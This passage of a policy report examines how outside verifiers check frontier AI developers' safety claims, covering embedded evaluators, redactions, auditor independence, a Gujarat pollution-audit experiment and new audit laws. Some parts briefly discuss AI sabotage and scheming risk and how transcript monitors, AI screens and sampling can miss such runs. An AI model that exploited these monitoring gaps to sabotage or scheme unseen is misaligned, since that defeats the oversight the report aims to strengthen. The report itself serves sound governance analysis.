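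| Statements by staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information | Apollo: needs an attestation or independent evidence |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, with no veto over findings | Confidential information. Transluce: no results on internal-only models |
| Objections | METR can challenge a redaction publicly | Both can explain the effect of redactions. Transluce: can also appeal to executives and a board committee |

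Anthropic's terms for METR are better for verifying almost any claim about the company as a whole. OpenAI's programme is more precise, because Apollo has four written claims to assess and readers will be able to see whether it reached a conclusion on each. A six-person team with a wide remit could spend months on interesting questions without settling whether a particular statement is true.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

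Critics said OpenAI's programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. Von Arx said that the assessors' scopes were narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate and had given each of them different terms. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without compulsion, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from later in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

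OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors have a way to turn what they hear informally into statements they can use. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

OpenAI can fairly say that the access is deep in places, since few outsiders have ever seen raw reasoning from an unreleased model. Standards are also lacking, and Anthropic made a similar point in September when it announced its partnership with Accenture. But the criticism is about what Altman promised, and neither point answers it. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it benefits from that access and so has reason to be polite. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow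 the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a fairer test of whether OpenAI means to keep the promise, even if late.

At Anthropic, only METR has employee-like access so far, and first-tier evaluators have weaker publication rights than Apollo or Transluce have at OpenAI.

### What a redacted report can establish

Redaction terms varied widely in 2026. For METR's four-company risk report, each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. After the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether it was complete. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in later evaluations.

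By November METR had secured stronger disclosure rights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR states in the opening lines that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

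METR still published a good deal, including its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement behind this was that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

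Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

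McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much weight each motive carried. The episode does show that Anthropic did not use redaction to hide an unwelcome conclusion. The report appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagreed with the company's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

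METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. This makes the missing evidence matter more, because another competent reader might have reached a different answer from the same documents. The public cannot see them, so it has only one organisation's judgment and no way to replicate it.

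A second verifier could check METR's conclusion without any wider publication. If an AI institute or another nonprofit read the unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and wrote down its own estimate before seeing METR's, readers would learn whether the conclusion depended on who reviewed the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

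An outsider can also check a report's redactions. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it gave METR the unredacted text. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Readers still cannot see the redacted evidence, but they get an independent opinion on whether the company cut more than it needed to.

METR began the November assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme. By late November, METR's list of updates included no report from the six embedded staff. Their first report will show how much Anthropic's "narrowly defined" redactions remove in practice.

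### Can six people cover a company?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of settled procedure. He also argued that six people with an employee's access receive an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, took the opposite view in the same article and called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Both men work for companies that sell security services, and neither offered a measure of how much six people can do.

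METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of how much work verification takes. Bot Mutiny reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, including around 15 interviews. That is about 27.5 person-weeks for a single large question. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough to answer about ten questions of that size if they did nothing else. They could verify a respectable number of claims, but far too few to examine everything a frontier developer does.

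Krell is too pessimistic about sampling. His phrase "sampling error dressed up as assurance" fairly describes auditors who report only on the areas they had time to reach, but the precision of a random sample from a complete list depends almost entirely on the sample's size. If a verifier checks 300 randomly chosen alerts and finds that staff handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1%, whether the company had 10,000 alerts or 10 million. Six people can easily check 300 alerts. The method requires a complete list and a verifier who selects the records, so the right to choose them matters more than the size of the verification team.

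Random sampling is very unlikely to catch rare events. If one of 100,000 runs contains an act of sabotage, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. To be sure of finding it, people or software must check every run. Six people each reading four transcripts an hour for 30 hours a week would get through 720 a week, less than 1% of the total.

A verifier can have an AI system read all the transcripts and pass on the suspicious ones. METR and Redwood had to do this when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A verifier who relies on such a screen therefore has to check the runs it doesn't flag. Suppose the screen flags 500 of the 100,000 runs, and the six spend the rest of the week reading 220 of the others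 at random. If they find nothing harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share of the unflagged runs is still about 1.35%, or some 1,350 runs. Planting violations would give them a better idea of what the screen misses.

Krell suggests that Anthropic should increase the number of embedded staff as its models become more capable. The number of claims that need checking would be a better guide to team size. A company could publish a list of these claims and mark which ones its evaluators have examined and when. Six people might be enough for a company with a dozen important claims and good logs, and readers would see if the list grew to 50 while the team stayed the same size.

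## Who chooses, pays and checks the verifiers

A developer with good logs and a complete list of claims can still influence the result by choosing who checks the claims. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, and experts told The Indian Express that this was a concern. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of an assessor's team.

### Three kinds of independence

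Software engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the engineering association IEEE (2005), divides independence into three parts:

- **Technical independence:** the checkers did not build the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
- **Managerial independence:** the checkers belong to a separate organisation. It decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
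- **Financial independence:** someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers cannot cut the work short by withholding money.

NASA has a programme that checks mission software in this way, and the programme's procedures refer to IEEE 1012 for definitions (NASA, 2023). The agency's software handbook explains that the programme is needed because NASA found problems well into operations even on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, which its best engineers had worked on.

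A 1993 National Academies report on Shuttle software warned that critical deadlines and tight budgets can tempt managers to scale back the checking. NASA has its chief of safety and mission assurance approve changes to the checking requirements so that a project cannot quietly relax them.

The programme is part of NASA, so it is independent of the people who run a mission but not of the agency. An AI company could copy this by giving an internal audit team its own budget and having it report directly to the board. That would probably catch more mistakes, but outsiders would still have reason to doubt the team's reports, because the whole company gains from a successful release.

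A verifier can have one kind of independence and lack another. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it used its own tasks and took no payment. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, so it lacked full managerial independence.

### How a client's choice biases the findings

A market can come to favour lenient verifiers even if every verifier is honest. Suppose half the verifiers are strict and pass 60% of claims, while the other half are lenient and pass 90% of similar claims. A developer whose claim passes keeps its verifier, and one whose claim fails picks a new one at random. In the long run, equal numbers of clients move in each direction:

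0.4 × (strict verifiers' share) × ½ = 0.1 × (lenient verifiers' share) × ½

The lenient verifiers therefore end up with four times as many clients as the strict ones, or 80% of the market. If they start with half the market, they have about 73% after five rounds. If developers deliberately looked for a lenient verifier, the same result would come faster.

A verifier that depends on the developer it checks for future business has a reason to become lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

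Verifiers face more pressure when they also do other business with the client. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud.

Money may not be the only cause of auditors' bias. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, an evaluator who spends months working beside a company's engineers could become too sympathetic to them even if the company paid the evaluator nothing.

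### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing these incentives would make auditors more truthful. They worked in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court order has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Private auditors visited each plant in the study for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported the results to the plant and the state regulator.

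The system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

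#### The experiment

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. These "back-checks" covered the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete for this work.
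4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen.

#### What the auditors reported

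The old system produced largely fictional data. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Many auditors seem to have written down a figure that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

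| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, mainly by changing how auditors behaved rather than by attracting better ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that those on plants in the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

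#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave other polluters much less reason to do so.

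The finding about auditors is better supported than the finding about pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the drop in pollution, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The two-year study also cannot show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

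### What carries over to AI

AI has much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat, since the company being examined chooses the examiner and often pays for the work. The most useful lesson is that the same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone else chose, paid and checked them. A regulator could also borrow the researchers' method of detecting false reports. If many developers' results cluster just inside a danger threshold, the regulator should have someone repeat a sample of the tests.

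Random assignment would be harder to copy. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but only one or two organisations may be qualified to test whether a model can help with a particular kind of weapon, and assigning verifiers at random achieves little with so few candidates.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of a model. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI verifiers may disagree because they used different test harnesses. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to copy each other's methods, which would increase the shared errors that make a joint verdict unreliable. Paying verifiers for accuracy would work better with planted faults, because the organisers know the right answer.

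Secrecy is a further difficulty, because back-checking an AI model would add to the risk of a leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a paper on outside testing, notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes their weights very valuable. A back-checker who takes a water sample, by contrast, learns little that a rival would pay for.

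Finally, a new verifier needs time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex fields such as financial auditing, and the same is probably true for AI verification.

### Who pays for verification now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally, leaving an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same few verifiers worked for several developers, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Their other funding came from a small group of recurring donors, companies and governments.

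#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that it would pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking new models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a figure for planned spending rather than Accenture's fee.

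The companies already had close commercial ties. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. By September 2026, Accenture had the largest deployment of Claude Code. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting business as well as its relationship with the client paying for the evaluation.

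Anthropic acknowledged that the funding arrangement was not ideal, writing in its announcement, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources" (quoted in CNBC, 2026). It said that no settled system for this existed and the work was too urgent to wait. These are fair reasons to pay a verifier temporarily, but not to choose one that also sells services built on Claude. Anthropic could have hired a firm without that second conflict, though perhaps one with fewer staff.

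#### METR and its donors

METR relies on donations. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It said it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

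Donations remove the most obvious conflict of interest but not every source of pressure. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings, and they can stop giving. A verifier that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access, which is part of what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic". Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 assessment, although METR approved the final text.

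#### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI has said that it offers outside testers payment or credits to use its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Credits can be worth a lot, since a single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000. OpenAI is also supplying tools and computing power for Apollo's embedded assessment. The conflict-of-interest disclosures in OpenAI's protocols should therefore list credits, tools and computing power as well as fees.

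Past joint work and the prospect of a sale can also affect an assessor's independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience makes Apollo better qualified, but it may now have to judge methods it helped to study. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, even if it has no such plans now.

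### The evaluators' open letter

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would fail this test at Anthropic because it has such business there, while METR would pass because it takes no payment and has no comparable business with the companies.

The rule is sensible and fairly easy to apply. It would have barred Andersen from consulting for Enron but still let the firm charge for audits. Duflo and colleagues note that American accounting law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

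However, "significant" needs a definition. A rule might bar a verifier if its other business with the developer, including sales of products built on the developer's models, exceeded 1% of the revenue of either the whole firm or the unit doing the evaluation. The unit needs a separate test because a contract that is tiny for a global consultancy could be vital to the team writing the report. The rule would also need to cover takeover talks, which produce no revenue until a deal closes.

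The letter's proposal would benefit its signatories by excluding large consultancies that compete with specialist evaluators. That is a reason to check the argument, but not to reject it. The proposal's larger weakness is that it still lets the developer choose the verifier and pay for the evaluation, the two arrangements that the Gujarat experiment changed.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
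|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | A contribution from every developer | Developers may withdraw or try to steer the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Officials who understand the field | There may be few qualified candidates |
| Rotation | Each new verifier must learn the company | A departing verifier still wants other clients |
| Cooling-off periods | Specialists spend time unable to work | Former employees may still hold shares |
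| Accreditation | Standards and a body to enforce them | A competent verifier may not be honest |
| Proficiency tests | Models with known faults | Verifiers may try harder than usual |
| Re-checks | A second team with access to secrets | Colleagues in a small field may protect each other |

#### Pooling the money and assigning the work

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay assessors in place of the developers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including support, $10 million would pay for 25 people, and five companies each contributing that amount would pay for 125. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the fund could soon run short of qualified people to hire.

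One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to start a fund to pay verifiers, and for an independent nonprofit to run it. The fund could begin without a new law, but a company that disliked the findings could stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

A regulator that assigned verifiers would also need to avoid obvious mismatches. It could let a developer object to any candidate with a specific conflict of interest, and it could then draw at random from the rest. The regulator would need staff who know which verifiers are competent in each field, and those staff would probably come from the same small pool as the verifiers.

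#### Rotation and cooling-off

Rotation limits how close a verifier can get to one client, but each new team has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three months, changing teams every year uses a quarter of the available time, while changing every three years uses about 8%. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but it did not stop the false reports because auditors who had to leave one plant still wanted a reputation that would attract other plants.

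Cooling-off periods do not remove the financial interest of a former employee who still owns shares, and Koivula and Tlaie note that staff often cannot sell their shares for some time. Verifiers should therefore keep these former employees off assessments of their old company until they have sold.

#### Testing the verifiers

An accrediting body can check a verifier's qualifications, security and methods. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, could help write the standards, but a group of evaluators is poorly suited to disciplining its own members. In the United States, a separate nonprofit body decides which auditors may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines those auditors. Governments could give a similar body power to license AI verifiers. Certification alone is not enough, since the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat were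 certified.

Verifiers could take proficiency tests, as laboratories that test for chemical weapons do. Suppose organisers prepare 20 models, each with one hidden flaw, and require a verifier to find at least 16 of the flaws. A verifier with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would pass about 96% of the time, while one with a 60% chance would pass about 5% of the time. Building 20 realistic models would be expensive, and organisers could not reuse them for long without the answers leaking. Organisers should include some of the test models in verifiers' ordinary work without telling them, because verifiers may be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested.

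Re-checks examine a verifier's real work, which can include conclusions that a competent verifier has deliberately made too favourable. Suppose three of a report's ten conclusions are too favourable and another party re-examines two of the ten at random. The chance of selecting at least one of the three is about 53%. If the verifier does the same in three successive reports, the chance of selecting at least one such conclusion across them rises to about 90%. The re-checker must also recognise the problem, which requires access to the same confidential evidence that the verifier had.

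Government institutes are good candidates for checking the verifiers' work. Like Gujarat's engineering colleges, they would not be competing for the verifiers' contracts, and some can handle classified material. But they often depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, which gives them their own reason to avoid disputes with developers.

#### Why one remedy is not enough

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform supported one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher pay and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to cover the work.

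The same reasoning suggests that AI programmes should start with a pooled fund, outside assignment of verifiers, and re-checks. The first two would remove the developer's control over the verifier's next contract, and re-checks would give the verifier a reason to do the work well. Rotation and accreditation are useful additions, but Gujarat had versions of both before its reform, and its audits were still unreliable.

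### The case for commercial verifiers

Paying a company to verify safety claims is not a mistake in itself. Gujarat's auditors were private firms before and after the reform, which made them more truthful and paid them more per audit.

Commercial firms can also grow faster than most charities. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. Accenture can move far more trained staff between projects than METR can. If developers need people to check thousands of alerts or confirm that monitors are running on every server, a large firm may be the only organisation able to supply them soon. Much of that work depends more on care and ordinary technical skill than on rare knowledge of scheming models.

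A law requiring outside checks could draw more people into verification. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Miles Brundage told the magazine in January that investors may also create demand. Fortune (2026) added that a listed AI company without safety auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if a later failure sank its share price.

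In principle, liability also gives a large firm more reason to be careful, because it has money to lose if it negligently approves a dangerous system, while a small nonprofit might simply close. Liability deters negligence only if courts hold verifiers responsible and contracts do not cap what they owe, and it may be hard to prove that a better assessment would have prevented the harm. Insurers could apply pressure earlier by offering lower premiums to developers that pass credible checks. Koivula and Tlaie warn that this is difficult for AI, because one failure could cause losses around the world at the same time.

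A firm with many clients also depends less on any one of them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, even in Gujarat. But Andersen had staff, wealthy clients and a famous name to protect, and its audits of Enron still failed. Commercial verifiers could do much of the routine work in AI if a fund or regulator hired them and someone else re-checked a sample of it. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic provides scale but lacks these safeguards.

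## What laws and agreements require, and what follows a failed check

Until now, developers have mostly chosen whether to let outsiders check their claims, but legislators have begun to change that. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, California has written rules for auditors, and a bill in Congress would license verifiers nationally. As of December 2026, none of the American audit requirements had taken effect.

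### Who must be checked, and against what

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

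A company that violates its own framework also violates the Illinois law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An exit criterion written into the framework therefore becomes a legal duty. This helps verifiers, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep criteria vague or leave them out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 53, California's earlier law on frontier developers, use the same template as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States.

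Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate verifiers. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and each report must list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had.

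Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have independent external evaluators test any model that poses "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines.

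The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require two kinds of check. A developer that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending there in September.

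The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition is the weakest part of the proposal, because two competent IVOs could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much risk a promising medical model justifies. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could supply the thresholds the definition lacks.

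The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Instrument | Who is checked, and by whom | Standard | How often | What the public sees | Sanction | Second verifier or re-run? |
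|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large developers, by an independent auditor | The law and the company's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Large developers, with no required auditor | The law and the company's own framework | No audit | Framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Neither |
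| California SB 813 (enacted) | Developers that choose to hire a designated IVO | Methods the IVO proposes when it applies | No set interval | The state's criteria for IVOs | An IVO can lose its designation | Neither |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Companies that commission a covered audit, by a registered auditor | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | No set interval | The auditor's registration details | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Neither |
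| EU code (in use, voluntary) | Signatories, by external evaluators | The code's rules for evaluations and the company's risk criteria | For each new model, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Evaluations must be reproducible, but nobody has to reproduce them |
| FRONTIER Act, audit (bill) | Large developers, by an independent auditor | The company's own framework | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Neither |
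| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Very large developers, by a licensed IVO | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The government may order a repeat assessment |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signatories, by an external auditor | Companies' internal controls | No legal duty | No legal duty | None in law | No legal duty |

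None of these instruments requires two verifiers to check the same claim. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. But the Under Secretary would not have to order one, and the bill does not require a different IVO to do the work. An IVO might validate a finding by rereading the file, without running the model again. A single sentence in the licensing rules could fix this by requiring a second IVO to re-run a random sample of the measurements behind each report.

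The fines would matter more to companies with less revenue. A developer with exactly $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would be about 22% of its revenue. For a developer with revenue of $100 million a day, it would be 1%. In Illinois, the maximum first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

### Designing a compliance review

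Legislators have left many details of an audit open. The 2025 paper *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the design of a review into six questions: who conducts it, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when reviews take place. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

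The invented company with the coding agent might apply the scheme as follows. The entries are illustrations, not the paper's recommendations.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | One firm the company picks | One firm with AI specialists, approved by the board | Two verifiers assigned from outside |
| What information do they use? | Policies and meeting records | Also logs and staff interviews | Also direct access to systems |
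| How do they assess compliance? | Tick off each written commitment | Grade each commitment, with reasons | Also plant violations and re-run key tests |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | A summary of findings | The full report, with limited redactions |
| How do findings affect the work? | Managers consider them | Managers must reply in writing | A serious finding blocks the next stage |
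| When does it happen? | Once | Every year | Every year and before each major release |

A company can choose a different level for each question. This makes the scheme practical, but some combinations can mislead. For example, if reviewers see only policies and meeting records, publishing their full report adds little, because they could not find out whether the monitor was running. The Illinois law avoids this combination by giving auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. Its audit frequency matches the middle column, but a bad finding does not block anything under the law.

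A company can also pass a compliance review with a framework that is too weak. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would assess whether the framework is adequate, which is the main reason to have them as well as auditors.

### After a check fails

Suppose training of the coding agent is paused, and the exit criterion allows at most six harmful runs in 600. The verifier finds nine, which puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs at about 2.6%, above the 2% limit. Or suppose the agent is already in use, and a pinned test fails on the live system but passes on the stored checkpoint, with no relevant change in the change log. In both cases someone has to decide what happens next, and the law mostly does not specify who.

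#### Who is told

In Illinois, the auditor reports to the company and has no legal duty to warn anyone else. Under California's AB 1405, the report also goes to the client. Illinois does protect safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors every quarter. Quarterly reporting may be soon enough for a complaint about policy, but an alarm that a monitor has stopped working needs an answer within minutes or hours.

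The FRONTIER Act would set a timetable for cases in which an IVO decides that its earlier approval no longer holds. A failed pinned test could easily lead to that decision.

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO decides that an earlier finding is no longer valid |
| 7 | It reports to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it will do |
| 21 | The IVO gives an opinion on whether that is enough |
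| 28 | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary |

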